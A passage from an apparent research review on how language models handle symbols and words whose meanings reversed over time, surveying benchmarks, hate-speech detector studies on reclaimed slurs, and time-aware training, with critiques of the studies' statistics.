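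Varied answers alone would not prove that a model was blending two meanings of a symbol, because a model that knew nothing about the symbol would also give varied answers. The answers would have to match the two documented meanings, and then match only the meaning from the relevant period once the question gave enough information to identify it. An answer that gives both meanings and dates each one does not count as blending.

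The model may also *project a later judgment backwards*, giving a symbol's later meaning even when the question names the earlier period. Retrospective text would cause this, as in the example that reached only 30%. Errors would suggest this cause if they persisted after the question named the period, consistently favored the later meaning, and were larger for symbols whose early history was mostly written later.

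In *Who Warmed the Archives?*, Creanga and Dinu (2026) tested for this kind of bias in climate history. Six models read old German weather descriptions and estimated how warm each month had been on a scale from −3 to 3. On average, their estimates were too cold for the centuries before 1800 and too warm afterwards. The trend hardly changed when Creanga and Dinu removed years and calendar phrases from the passages and retested four of the models. They take this as a sign that the models were applying a present-day assumption rather than working out the era.

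That conclusion seems too strong for the evidence. The old spellings remained, so the models could still have recognized the century, and if they had simply assumed that the past was as warm as the present, their early estimates would not have been too cold. The method would still be useful for symbols. If a model gave a passage from 1978 the later meaning both with and without its date clues, the clues evidently made no difference.

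A model can also have learned a symbol's history but not mention it by default. Meta's Llama 2 had training text up to September 2022, but it tended to give answers from around 2019 to questions about changing facts. In *Set the Clock*, Zhao, Brumbaugh and colleagues (2024) trained it further on 2022 answers to questions chosen because it could already sometimes get them right. Its score on other, undated questions, judged by the answers for 2022, rose by up to 62%. Much of the newer knowledge must already have been in the model. Someone who asks only "What does this garment stand for?" therefore can't distinguish a model that lacks the history from one that leaves it out. Post-training can change what a model mentions by default, though human ratings from different years can be just as mixed as the text.

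A correct answer to a direct question also doesn't show that the model will use the earlier meaning elsewhere. When van Adrichem and colleagues told models in the prompt that it was a different year, the models gave the new year 94.6% of the time, but their verb tenses shifted to match it only 1.7% of the time. A model might likewise give the correct meaning of a chador at a 1978 march, then write a story set at that march in which the garment signals loyalty to the state.

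## Tests of whether models can report an earlier meaning

Nobody seems to have published a test of whether language models can report what the swastika, the pink triangle, Pepe the Frog or St George's Cross meant at different dates. (Pepe is a cartoon frog that far-right internet users took up in the mid-2010s, and St George's Cross is the red cross on England's flag.) Researchers have tested how well models describe the history of ordinary words, imitate the writing of an earlier period, predict past survey answers and interpret old weather reports. These studies provide indirect evidence about symbols whose meaning has reversed, and some of that evidence is weak.

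Open Magazine's *Elon Musk attracts sharp attack over ‘swastika’ from Indians on social media* printed a reply from Grok, the chatbot of Musk's company xAI. A user had asked it to distinguish the swastika from the *Hakenkreuz*, the German name for the Nazi emblem. Grok described the sacred sign first and then the Nazi party's adoption of it in the 1920s. So a model can give both meanings, with a date, for what may be the best-documented reversal. But the question already distinguished the two symbols, and one reply can't show how often Grok would mention both meanings unprompted.

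The closest thing to a direct test compares regions instead of periods. *CuRSE-Bench* (Jang, Son and colleagues, 2026) contains 10,709 descriptions of everyday scenes, each including something harmful in one region and unremarkable elsewhere, such as an insulting gesture or a political code. A language model scored each scene for harm from 0 to 10, both with no cultural instructions and in the role of an anthropologist of the relevant region. It scored the harm 0.82 points lower on average without the role. The two sets of scores roughly matched on 2,648 control prompts whose harm can be recognized without local knowledge, so the role had not simply made the model harsher.

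Researchers could run the same comparison with and without a date. But Jang and colleagues discarded every item whose meaning was disputed or depended strongly on context, and that rule would exclude most symbols with coexisting meanings. Their political and religious categories, where political symbols would fall, also have no control prompts. Tests of reclaimed words, such as the audit of automated moderation in *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026), concern how communities use those words now.

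### A century of word meanings

In *The dynamics of meaning through time*, Alrefaie, Salem and colleagues (2025) tested whether models can track how meanings have changed over the past century. They asked each model for a table with one row per decade, from the 1920s to the 2020s, giving a term's meaning and synonyms as people would have understood it at the time. Experts scored the tables for factual accuracy and comprehensiveness, each out of 22, apparently two points for each of the 11 decades.

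The paper describes a diverse list of terms but reports results for only two, "data mining" and "Michael Jackson". The model listed as ChatGPT4o scored 22 for accuracy on the first and 21 on the second. Claude Instant, an early Anthropic model, scored 22 on "data mining" and has no result for "Michael Jackson". The smallest version of Meta's Llama 2 scored 0 and 1. A Llama model with extra training on computer code scored higher on both terms than a general one twice its size. Alrefaie and colleagues attribute this to the code training, but with only two terms, the difference could easily be chance.

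Neither term's political meaning reversed. Nobody in the 1920s used "data mining" for the analysis of databases, and Jackson was born in 1958, so for the early decades a good answer would mostly say that the modern meaning did not exist yet. Jackson's reputation did change, especially after the child abuse allegation of 1993, but a single total per model can't show whether the model described that change correctly.

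The request for a table also presupposes that the meaning changed. A model that invented a slightly different meaning for every decade might appear to know the history, and only a test that included terms with stable meanings would reveal the invention. The models date from about 2022 to 2024 and are far less capable than current ones. The assessment therefore shows that some older models could produce an accurate decade-by-decade history of two familiar terms when asked for one, but it is weak evidence of how models handle a symbol whose political meaning reversed.

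### Words that became hostile

In *HALTT*, Franzese, Benamara and colleagues (2026) used models to find English words that had acquired a hateful meaning while keeping an ordinary one, as "snowflake" has. They wanted a word list for testing hate-speech detectors, but the way they built it also provides some evidence of what models know about the past.

Merging nine lists of abusive or offensive words produced 21,263 candidates. Dropping very short words, plurals and anything without a structured entry in Wiktionary, the online dictionary, left 6,696. A further filter kept the 2,503 that had at least one neutral and one derogatory definition and appeared at least four times each in American newspapers from 1770 to 1964 and in online posts from 2001 to 2024.

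At the next step, the small model Qwen3-4B-Instruct judged whether each word had both an offensive and an inoffensive meaning. Franzese and colleagues hid the word and showed only its definitions, without dates, because they expected a model that saw the word to fall back on present-day associations and treat a word that is offensive now as if it always had been. The model kept 522 words. When they also gave it solved examples and quotations, it kept 2,427, which made the step almost useless.

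The researchers hid the word to avoid present-day bias, which they assumed from earlier research and did not measure. To measure it, they would have had to repeat the step with the words visible and compare the judgments. Hiding the word may have made little difference in some cases, because a definition can reveal it. For example, one definition of "snowflake" is a crystal of snow.

Two larger models, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, then went through the 522 words twice, once as a linguist from the early 20th century and once as a modern computational linguist who specializes in online safety. In each role, the model picked out the words that counted as hateful in that era. A word picked in only one role became a candidate for a change in meaning.

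The results were very unstable. Franzese and colleagues ran the procedure ten times with each model. On average, two runs of the same model had about 20% of their words in common, while a run of one model and a run of the other had about 5% in common. On a common measure of overlap, two runs that each flagged ten words and agreed on three would score 18%, because they would share 3 of the 17 different words flagged between them. Pooling each model's ten runs gave lists of 48 and 36 words, with 23 on both. The researchers removed four of these by hand, including "troll" and "yahoo", leaving the final 19.

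Asking Gemini twice which words had become hateful would therefore have produced two largely different lists. Part of this instability probably comes from the task, since it is easy to miss words when picking them out of a list of 522, and answers about one word at a time might be steadier. Even so, the instability is a good reason not to trust a test that asks each question only once.

The prompts also contained some of the answers. The prompt for the early linguist listed "snowflake" and "retarded" as words that were not offensive, and both are among the final 19. "Snowflake" was also one of five words that the researchers chose in advance to check that their filters weren't removing good cases. All five passed, but the result for "snowflake" is weak evidence because the prompt had already labeled it as not offensive.

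The two prompts also differed in how they defined hate speech, not just in the period. The historical one covered words that attack protected groups, such as those based on race or religion, while the modern one also covered "social categories". "Scab", meaning a strikebreaker, fits the modern definition much better. The final list includes it as a word that became derogatory, but trade unionists were using it as an insult well before 1900. The models may have been responding to the definition more than to the date.

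All 19 words moved from neutral to hostile. Franzese and colleagues attribute this to their sources, since old newspapers rarely printed slurs and most of the modern text comes from extremist forums. The starting lists probably contributed too, because their compilers were collecting offensive words and would seldom have included a former insult that no longer offends anyone. So the one-way result is not evidence that reclamation is rare or that models fail to recognize it.

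### Answering as people did at the time

Reporting a symbol's earlier meaning partly means reporting what people thought at the time. *ChronoCulture* (2026) tests how well six models predict a country's actual answers to survey questions in different years. The models often matched a country's attitudes at one point in time, but their predictions changed little from year to year. When attitudes had changed sharply, the models predicted the direction of the change better than its size. Naming the year did not reliably improve the predictions.

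The gap was widest for political and economic topics and for many non-Western populations, which is discouraging for a case like the headscarf in Iran. But survey attitudes can change without a change in a symbol's meaning. For example, support for compulsory veiling could fall by half while everyone still agreed on what a chador signified.

Other researchers have tested whether models can write as someone from the period would have. In *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?*, Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens (2025) first tried prompting alone. They gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, passages from books published between 1905 and 1914, told it the date and asked it to continue in the same style. They then used a model they had trained to date American texts to estimate when each continuation was written. Its estimates peaked in the early 20th century for the real books,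 but in the 21st century for GPT-4o's continuations.

The Jensen-Shannon divergence measures the mismatch. It is zero when two distributions are identical and increases as they separate. For GPT-4o, the divergence was 0.310 with one example passage and 0.350 with 20, so more examples did not help. For a small model trained only on books from 1880 to 1914, it was 0.006. Further training on about 2,000 period passages reduced the divergence to 0.002 for a smaller version of GPT-4o.

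A model can imitate an old style while still expressing modern ideas, so the researchers also chose 250 passages on subjects that people understood differently in 1914. Alsace was part of Germany, for instance, and many doctors blamed beriberi on a fungus instead of a poor diet. Expert readers found 64% of GPT-4o's answers plausible for 1914, and 80% of those from small models with extra training on such passages. The readers found this hard and agreed with one another only moderately. In an easier test, experts tried to pick out the real passage from a set that also included three models' answers, and succeeded 56% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

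Depending on the model, up to a fifth of answers contained a disclaimer such as "in 1914, it is not yet known that". Such an answer gets the date right but describes the period from a later point of view. That would be acceptable in an explanation of what a chador meant in 1978, but not in dialogue for a character wearing one then.

### The Chronologic benchmark

Newer models do much better at this. Chronologic, which Underwood and colleagues released in September 2026, has 866 questions based on 187 English-language texts from 1831 to 1930, including diaries, trial records, textbooks and novels. Each question comes with some context, usually the date, the kind of publication and something about the author. Some questions ask for facts as people then knew them, or for a missing phrase or sentence. Others ask for a passage that a particular writer might have written, such as a theosophical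 magazine's view in 1903 of what happens to the soul after death. The right answer to 62 questions is that the information was not available. For example, a radio handbook of 1924 could not have explained an antenna that did not exist until the 1940s.

Two versions of Anthropic's Claude judge the answers. For 520 of the simpler questions, the judge compares the model's answer with the real one, without labels, and passes it if it is at least as good. The other 346 questions allow partial credit. There the judge sees two answers at a time and picks the one that fits the context better, choosing among the model's answer, genuine passages and several weaker alternatives. A Bradley-Terry model, which works much like chess ratings, converts the wins and losses into a strength θ for each answer, such that:

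P(answer i beats answer j) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − θⱼ))

One question is how a US Army engineer in 1861 would have compared the new large smooth-bore coastal guns with rifled ones. The two genuine passages have strengths of 4.33 and 1.40, and GPT-4o's answer has a strength of −1.65. By the formula, even the weaker genuine passage would beat GPT-4o's answer about 95% of the time. The last step converts an answer's distance from the average genuine passage into a score between 0 and 1, on which the average genuine passage is set at 0.90. GPT-4o's answer scored 0.16.

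GPT-4o had written that both kinds of gun would be useful "until rifled technology matures further". In 1861 it was still uncertain whether rifled guns would prevail. The judge gives no reasons, but Underwood and colleagues think this phrase probably counted against the answer. It is a small example of projecting a later judgment backwards, and the error has no obvious political cause.

The scores below are out of 100. For the row marked "wrong contexts", the researchers shuffled the descriptions so that each question was paired with another question's context.

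| Model | Filling gaps | Writing passages and dialogue | Facts and inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 35.0 | 26.0 | 65.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 65.6 | 44.0 | 68.9 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 85.8 | 60.9 | 98.2 |
| Kimi K3 | 85.7 | 66.6 | 94.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 89.9 | 68.0 | 93.1 |
| GPT-5.4, wrong contexts | 83.7 | 54.3 | 85.9 |
| GPT-5.6 | 91.0 | 71.7 | 92.3 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 93.0 | 71.4 | 96.1 |

Recent models have nearly mastered the factual questions, but none scores above 71.7 on writing, where genuine period text averages about 90. GPT-5.6 scores about 46 points higher on writing than GPT-4o, which was released two years earlier. The writing scores are approximate. Six human readers agreed with the scoring method on 69% of pairs, about as often as they agreed with each other. A gap between two models is statistically significant only if it is at least about 11 points, so the best few models are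 effectively tied. The results include no Anthropic models because the judges are Anthropic models.

Models recognized a fitting answer more easily than they wrote one. Underwood and colleagues asked models to choose between the genuine passage and an answer of their own that had scored below 0.5. The reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, chose the genuine passage 71% to 84% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. They may have done this partly by spotting machine-written prose. In an informal trial, Claude Opus 5 rejected a sentence about a dress sleeve, supposedly from an American magazine of the 1870s, because it named neither a fabric nor a type of sleeve. Either way, a multiple-choice test of symbols would probably exaggerate how well a model can use an earlier meaning in its own writing.

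Shuffling the contexts lowered GPT-5.4's scores by 6 to 14 points, with the largest drop on writing. This shows that the stated context affects the answers, which seems to conflict with the finding in *ChronoCulture* that naming a year does not reliably help. But Chronologic's descriptions often include the author's nationality, occupation and outlook, so the year alone may have contributed little. Models may also handle 19th-century English prose better than past opinion in dozens of countries. Someone asking a model about a symbol would be wise to name the place and the group as well as the year.

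Underwood and colleagues read the answers and found that current models tend to caricature the past. The models have characters in 19th-century novels say "thee" and "thou" where the real characters would not, and they make women exaggeratedly pious. This is nearly the opposite of present-day bias, because it overstates how different people were from people today. A model with this habit might portray every woman who wore a chador in 1978 as a revolutionary, although many considered it simply a garment.

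The ranking changes with how the models are measured. For models whose internal probabilities are accessible, the researchers also compared the probability each model assigned to the genuine answer with those it assigned to the alternatives. Talkie, a model trained only on pre-1930 text, ranked first of the seven models measured this way, but scored just 32.9 on writing. Some modern models did worse than chance on gap-filling and writing questions because they assigned higher probability to modern phrasing than to authentic phrasing. A similar test of symbols would need to present each meaning in the same style to avoid measuring the wording instead.

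Chronologic covers published English up to 1930. Most of the reversals discussed so far happened later, and the texts mostly reflect the views of people who could get into print. It is good evidence that models can now answer factual questions about a period but still write about it unconvincingly. It does not show how they would handle a symbol whose meaning later reversed.

### Errors that depend on the century

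In the weather study by Creanga and Dinu, the models' answers can be checked against those of climate historians, who had already rated how warm or cold each month was compared with the local norm. For each model, Creanga and Dinu subtracted the historians' rating from the model's, then fitted a straight line to the differences across 702 descriptions from 1500 to 2000. The slope was positive for all six models, ranging from 0.13 points per century for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 0.34 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. In the retest without dates, the slopes ranged from 0.12 to 0.35.

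Gemini's slope adds up to about 1.7 points over five centuries, on a scale from −3 to 3. But the year accounts for only about 1% to 5% of the variation in models' errors on individual descriptions, so knowing the century would barely help predict any one error. The trend would matter much more to a historian who used a model to compare average temperatures in the 1600s and the 1900s, because averaging would reduce the other variation but leave the trend.

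The sample is also uneven, which could create a false trend. The 300 descriptions from before 1900 include equal numbers of cold, average and warm months, but the 402 later ones come from another experiment and are not balanced. If a model keeps its ratings near zero, it will rate cold months too warm and warm months too cold, so a period with more cold months will show a warm bias whatever its date. Creanga and Dinu tried to rule this out by analysing cold, average and warm months separately. Gemini's slope was even steeper among cold months, at 0.39, so the imbalance is unlikely to explain the whole trend.

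They also note that the vocabulary of weather may have changed. A writer in 1550 and one in 1950 may have meant different things by "a severe frost". If so, some of the error would come from applying the wrong period's meaning to a word. The study would then be more relevant to political symbols, but it would no longer show much about what models assume about the climate.

An overall score can hide this kind of error. In a comparison on 20th-century descriptions, Gemini's ratings and those of a simple method based on word frequencies both had a correlation of 0.32 with the historians' ratings, but Gemini's average error was nearly twice as large, at 1.72 points against 0.90. A model could likewise do well on a test of symbols overall while getting most of the early periods wrong, so researchers should report results for each period separately.

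### What a direct test would need

A direct test should take its reference answers from dated sources, since a later encyclopedia entry may already contain the bias that researchers want to detect. For example, *Semantic Journeys* (2021) used dated posts to track which words people used most like the frog emoji. In 2012 and 2013 these were animal words such as "lizard" and "bunny". From 2015 they included "pepe", "hate" and a racial slur, and by 2017 the emoji was partly returning to the meaning it had in a harmless joke of 2014. A test could therefore have different correct answers for 2013, 2016 and 2017. For flags and garments, researchers would have to rely on reports, captions and diaries from the time.

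Each symbol would need questions with and without a date. For the chador, researchers could ask a model what it signifies politically in Iran, then what it signified in 1978, and then how opposition newspapers described it that year. They could also ask for a short scene set in 1978, to see whether the model uses the meaning it has just stated. Because Gemini's lists varied so much between runs, researchers should ask every question many times and in several wordings. They should also include some dates before the symbol had any political meaning, to check whether the model invents one.

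The reference answers should record several groups' readings, as *Mind the Gesture* (2025) does for gestures. Five annotators rated each gesture for a given country. All five annotators for Turkey rated the OK sign hateful, and all five for Argentina rated it inoffensive. Averaging these ratings would make the sign moderately offensive, which is wrong for both countries. *Meaning Is Not A Metric* (2025) argues more generally that systems should preserve such differences and not reduce them to a single value. Researchers can't recruit annotators from 1978, so they would have to reconstruct the groups from documents. They could then give a model credit for naming a documented group and its reading, and deduct credit if it presented that reading as everyone's.

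Finally, the test needs symbols whose meaning did not change. The hammer and sickle, for example, has stood for communism since soon after the Russian Revolution, although people have always disagreed about whether communism is good. Suppose a model correctly answers 90% of dated questions about reversed symbols in recent periods but only 60% in early ones, while its accuracy on unchanged symbols falls from 95% to 85%. The 10-point drop for unchanged symbols suggests a general weakness on older periods, and the reversal may explain the other 20 points of the drop for reversed symbols. Researchers would then check whether the wrong answers mostly gave the later meaning, as present-day bias predicts, or exaggerated the earlier one.

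The main practical difficulty is that few reversals are well documented. With 20 symbols and one right-or-wrong result each, a score of 60% would have a margin of error of about 21 points either way. More questions about the same symbols would help only a little, because a model that misunderstands the chador in one question will probably misunderstand it in the next. With so few symbols, the test should include some whose new meaning is still rare in print, such as the uncovered hair of women at pro-government rallies in Tehran in 2026. Only those symbols can show whether a model favors common meanings or recent ones.

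## How hate-speech detectors cope with words that change sides

A hate-speech detector is a program that labels a post as hateful or acceptable, usually so that a platform can remove it or pass it to a human moderator. Detectors are a useful test of how models handle reversals because they have to output a single label, while an assistant can explain that a word was once harmless and is now an insult. If the posts have dates, researchers can count the wrong labels year by year. Many detectors are now language models with a short prompt, so the results are also relevant to chatbots.

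### Twenty models and six years of posts

Di Bonaventura, McGillivray and colleagues (2025), in *Hatevolution*, tested 20 models, ranging from small open ones to OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google's Perspective API, which scores how toxic a text is. Their first experiment tested how well the models coped as words changed. One of their examples is "gammon", a British word for ham that became a political insult. The models labeled Reddit comments from 2017 to 2022 as "respectful" or "toxic", and the researchers compared these labels with ones people had already assigned.

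They scored each model by F1, which combines two measures. Precision is the share of posts a detector calls hateful that really are hateful, and recall is the share of all hateful posts that it catches:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A detector with a precision of 0.75 and a recall of 0.60 on the hateful label has an F1 of 0.67 for that label. Macro F1 is the average of this score and the F1 for the non-hateful label.

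GPT-4o had the best average, but its F1 on hateful posts fell from 0.76 in 2017 to 0.60 in 2022. Most of the other models also got worse on hateful posts over the period and better on non-hateful ones. Di Bonaventura and colleagues argue that the models rely on older associations, which have more evidence in the training data, and so miss newer insults. If so, this would be good evidence that models favour whichever meaning is more common in their training data.

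However, F1 also depends on how common hateful posts are, and their share appears to have changed a great deal. The small model FLAN-T5-small scored zero on hateful posts in every year, evidently because it labeled nearly every post non-hateful. For such a model, recall on non-hateful posts is 1 and precision is p, the share of posts that are non-hateful, so its non-hateful F1 is 2p/(1 + p). Its scores of 0.671 in 2017 and 0.828 in 2022 imply that the hateful share fell from about 50% to about 29%.

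If a detector had called every post hateful, its F1 on hateful posts would have fallen from 0.66 to 0.45 over the same years, without any change in its behaviour. A model's two F1 scores and the share of posts that are hateful also determine its recall. The table applies this to GPT-4o. The second and third columns of figures come directly from the formula or the published scores, and the other two are inferred.

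| Year | Hateful share (inferred) | F1 if every post is called hateful | GPT-4o's F1 on hateful posts | GPT-4o's recall (inferred) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 50% | 0.66 | 0.76 | 81% |
| 2018 | 38% | 0.55 | 0.71 | 88% |
| 2019 | 33% | 0.50 | 0.67 | 87% |
| 2020 | 32% | 0.48 | 0.64 | 81% |
| 2021 | 30% | 0.47 | 0.63 | 85% |
| 2022 | 29% | 0.45 | 0.60 | 81% |

GPT-4o's F1 fell between 2017 and 2022 mostly because the mix of posts changed. The model caught about the same share of hateful posts in both years, but it wrongly flagged about 36% of non-hateful posts in 2022, compared with 31% in 2017. If both rates had stayed at their 2017 levels, the changing mix alone would have lowered its F1 to about 0.63, which accounts for roughly four-fifths of the decline.

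mT0-large, which Di Bonaventura and colleagues use to illustrate the trend, shows even less change. Its F1 on hateful posts fell from 0.50 to 0.38, but by the same calculation it caught about 49% of hateful posts and wrongly flagged about 44% of non-hateful ones in both years.

These inferred figures are approximate because the researchers left unusable answers out of the scores. The 2017 figures are the least certain, since most of the comments date from 2020 or later. Still, the inferred shares are consistent with the source of the comments. Haber, Vidgen and colleagues (2023) report in *Improving the Detection of Multilingual Online Attacks with Rich Social Media Data* that 945 of the 3,000 comments in their test set, just under a third, were attacks.

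The comments are also a poor place to look for English words that changed sides. Haber and colleagues were studying the languages of Singapore and its neighbours, so they filtered out comments written only in English. About 81% of the remaining comments were in Indonesian, and the English version came from Google Translate, so "gammon" in its British sense would hardly ever appear. They labelled comments as "online attacks" if they showed aggression towards an identifiable target. Of the 945 attacks, 679 were aimed at individuals and only 81 at social groups. They also chose most of the comments by searching for abusive terms or using a model to pick informative cases, so the share of attacks in a given year partly reflects their sampling.

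The experiment therefore provides little evidence either way about changed meanings. A better version would keep the share of hateful posts constant across years, report recall and false alarms separately, and focus on posts containing words whose meanings are known to have reversed.

### New words and undated benchmarks

The second experiment in *Hatevolution* used 341 pairs of sentences. The second sentence in each pair replaced one word with a new word or expression of the same meaning, such as "doomscrolling" or "long covid", so a good detector should give both sentences the same label. Six of the 20 models gave the two sentences different labels in more than 10% of pairs, and GPT-4o did so in 9.4%. Perspective API did so in only 2.9% and had the highest macro F1, at 0.71.

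Some of the pairs used an old word in a new sense, such as "ice" for a vehicle with a petrol or diesel engine. These pairs are the closest to a reversal, but on average the models changed their labels slightly less often on them than on the other kinds. GPT-4o changed its label on 8.5% of them, which seems to be only four sentences out of 47. Because the two versions in each pair were designed to mean the same thing, the experiment tests whether unfamiliar vocabulary changes a detector's label, not whether the detector can detect that a familiar word has become hostile.

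Di Bonaventura and colleagues then tested whether standard benchmarks, which are test sets without dates, predict how well models do in their two experiments. They compared model rankings using Spearman's correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. The published correlations with four benchmarks ranged from −0.15 to −0.28 for the Reddit comments and from −0.31 to 0.19 for the sentence pairs. They conclude that undated benchmarks are an unreliable guide to performance over time.

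All eight of the 90% confidence intervals include zero, so the published correlations don't establish a negative relationship. They also don't match the scores published in the same paper. Ranking the 20 models by those scores gives correlations of 0.66 to 0.75 between the Reddit comments and each benchmark. FLAN-T5-small, for example, comes last on the benchmark HateCheck and second to last on the Reddit comments. This is the opposite of the published finding, though much of the agreement comes from weak models that do badly on everything.

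There is still a good case for dated tests, but these correlations add little to it.

### Reclaimed slurs and the identity of the speaker

A reclaimed slur has both a hostile and a friendly meaning, so a reader often needs to know who is speaking to tell which is intended. A gay man may use an anti-gay slur affectionately with his friends, while a stranger who directs the same word at them is abusing them. The date of a post does little to distinguish these uses.

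*IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* examined 300 posts, 100 for each of three slurs: the n-word, the anti-gay f-word and the b-word. For each slur, six to nine members of the targeted community annotated the posts. They said whether they would want a moderation system to report each post as hate speech if its author belonged to their community, and whether they would want this if the author did not.

Perspective API gives a post the same score whoever wrote it, so the researchers compared that score with the share of annotators who would report the post. For the n-word, the average gap was 0.42 when annotators assumed a Black author and 0.14 when they assumed an outsider. In effect, the service scored every post containing the word as if an outsider had written it. The gaps for the f-word were almost equal, at 0.31 and 0.30, and for the b-word the service's scores were slightly closer to annotators'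 judgments when they assumed a woman had written the post.

Some of the detector's largest errors involved context that people could supply. It gave a high score to a remark about smoking twenty cigarettes at once because the remark used a British slang word for a cigarette that is also an anti-gay slur. It also scored song lyrics as an attack, and did the same with a post that strung slurs together to mock people who talk that way.

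But the annotators often disagreed. Krippendorff's alpha measures agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. Alpha ranged from 0.05 to 0.18 on what kind of reclamation, if any, a post contained, and from 0.19 to 0.33 on whether the slur was derogatory. The annotators saw only the text, and two of them read one post about "a lemonade moment" in opposite ways because only one took it as a reference to Beyoncé.

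Knowing the author's identity would not settle every case either. One trans interviewee thought the f-word was for gay men to reclaim and did not use it in a reclaimed way. Interviewees also said older people mostly use the b-word as an insult, while younger people are more likely to reclaim it. A reader might therefore want to know the author's age as well as the date of the text. The annotators were recruited from groups for AI researchers, so their views may be unusual even within their own communities.

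A follow-up, *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026), tested four newer general-purpose models and four newer moderation systems on the same 300 posts. It measured their agreement with the annotators' majority view using Cohen's kappa, which also puts chance at zero. Across all three slurs, kappa ranged from −0.10 to 0.30, and for the n-word nearly every system scored below zero. About 59% of the posts were reclaimed uses, so always answering "reclaimed" would be right that often. Only GPT-4o and OpenAI's moderation system did better, and only when the prompt included definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use.

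The low kappa for the n-word may reflect disagreement among the annotators rather than poor classification by the systems. When *IYKYK* reduced the question to reclaimed or not, the annotators' agreement on that word was −0.025, no better than chance. The majority answer was therefore close to arbitrary for many posts, and even an excellent detector would have trouble matching it. WildGuard failed more clearly, since it flagged every reclaimed post as harmful, but its developers built it to screen requests to chatbots, not social media posts.

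Newer models have much less trouble with artificial test sentences. In *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, Wang and Song (2026) tested four recent models, including DeepSeek Flash and GLM-5.3-Flash, on HateCheck's 3,728 short cases. All four had a balanced accuracy (the average of accuracy on hateful and non-hateful cases) above 0.95. The models seemed to raise more false alarms for some groups than others, but most of this difference disappeared when Wang and Song compared identical sentences about each group. They traced the difference to reclaimed slurs, which HateCheck includes only for some groups. Reclaimed slurs still caused errors even though the models may have seen HateCheck, which has been public since 2021, in training.

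### MultiPRIDE

The largest comparison of detectors on reclaimed language so far is MultiPRIDE, a competition at EVALITA 2026, an evaluation campaign for Italian language technology. *MultiPRIDE at EVALITA 2026* (Ferrando, Draetta and colleagues, 2026) describes how 19 teams tried to identify reclaimed terms in 4,983 social media posts from 2020 to 2022. Five native speakers from a pool of 165 judged each post, and the organizers tried to balance each group of five by gender and LGBTQ+ identity. The teams trained their systems on 60% of the posts, and the organizers scored them on the rest.

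| Language | Posts | Reclaimed posts | Annotator agreement (alpha) | Best macro F1 | Same system's F1 on reclaimed posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italian | 1,811 | 346 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.83 |
| Spanish | 1,461 | 221 | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.62 |
| English | 1,711 | 147 | 0.16 | 0.64 | 0.35 |

Macro F1 overstates the English result, because most of the posts are not reclaimed and those are easy to classify. The winning English system combined Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 with a database of reclaimed terms. It found 37% of the reclaimed posts, and about two-thirds of the posts it labeled as reclaimed were not. Some of these errors may come from mistakes in the dataset's own labels. One English post is labeled as reclaimed although its author reports using a slur for trans people only when working on cars, which has little to do with a community reclaiming the word.

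The best scores follow the same order as the annotators' agreement, but Italian was probably also easier because some words in its data almost always have the same label. In the published counts, *forcio* and its variants, which swap two letters of the slur *frocio*, occur 61 times, always in reclaimed posts. "Trans" occurs 456 times, only five of them reclaimed. A system could score well by memorizing each word's usual label, but it would fail as soon as hostile users adopted the altered spelling. The word alone is much less informative for *frocio* and its plural, which have 43 reclaimed uses and 105 others.

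The selection of posts could encourage another shortcut. The organizers kept posts that also contained terms such as "pride", "rainbow" or "rights", to raise the chance of finding reclaimed uses. They acknowledge that systems may have learned to respond to these surrounding words. A reclaimed use in a private joke between friends, with none of these words nearby, would be harder to classify.

A second part of the competition added profile descriptions of the people who wrote the Italian and Spanish posts. The organizers expected the profiles to help, but more than half of the systems entered in both parts did worse with them, and none improved its macro F1 by more than about 0.03. Several teams blamed generic descriptions such as "Music lover" or "Madrid", which don't show whether the writer belongs to the community. One team, which trained a separate model to estimate membership from posts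 and profiles, scored below the organizers' simple baseline in Italian and no better than it in Spanish.

The speaker's identity matters, but a short post and a profile often don't reveal it. *IYKYK* also opposes trying to predict it, because a system that guesses who is gay or Black could be used for surveillance. Even a correct guess wouldn't settle who has the standing to reclaim a word, because members of the same community disagree about that.

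### From labels to explanations

A detector's label doesn't show whether the model lacks a word's history or has learned it but didn't use it. The same is true of a model's answer to a question that doesn't specify a period. Poor results from detectors therefore don't show that an assistant would describe the same word badly.

Hate-speech detectors are still relevant because assistants also have to act on an interpretation. A user may ask an assistant to translate a post containing a slur, or to help decide whether to report it, and the assistant may refuse or give a warning. An assistant that describes reclamation accurately could still treat every reclaimed use as abuse.

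Experiments by Chance and Chang give some reason to expect this. When they added definitions to the prompt, the models' explanations began to repeat words from those definitions, such as "camaraderie" and "low opinion". "Reclamatory" even became the most distinctive word in explanations of why a use of the n-word was derogatory. The definitions improved F1 for four systems, including GPT-4o, but lowered it for two others. One of the four, Google's ShieldGemma, improved mainly because it became more lenient towards both reclaimed and derogatory posts.

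Explanations can still reveal an inconsistent standard that labels alone would not explain. Wang and Song compared sentences that differed only in the group they mentioned. One model, Hy4 Preview, missed hateful statements about women more often than the same statements about other groups. In 22 of 30 such cases, it described the statement about women as personal dislike or denied that it targeted a group, while citing protected status for at least one other group. Giving the models a definition that listed sex as a protected characteristic didn't close the gap. Wang and Song treat these explanations as a model's stated criteria, which may differ from what produced the label.

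The same method could test words that change sides. Researchers could give a model the same post several times, changing only the stated author or year, and ask for a label and an explanation each time. If the explanations said that a community had reclaimed the word but the model flagged the post regardless of the author, the problem would be in how the model applied that information. If the model gave only the hostile meaning, even when asked about the word's history, it would probably lack the information.

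## Training models with dates or on a single period

Putting a date in the question is the easiest way to ask a model about an earlier period, but the answer also depends on associations the model learned from undated text. Researchers have also tried two changes to training. In *time-aware pretraining*, the model receives the date of each text, or its design keeps the periods separate. A *period model* learns only from text written before a chosen date.

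### Why a date in the prompt may not be enough

Telling a finished model the date can change less than it seems to. The clearest evidence is the gap that van Adrichem and colleagues at Stanford reported in August 2026 between the year a model states and the year its verb tenses imply. The *declarative* year is the average year the model gives in response to ten prompts, such as a request for a story about the current year. The *associative* year is the present implied by the verb tenses it uses after openings such as "In 1960 there".

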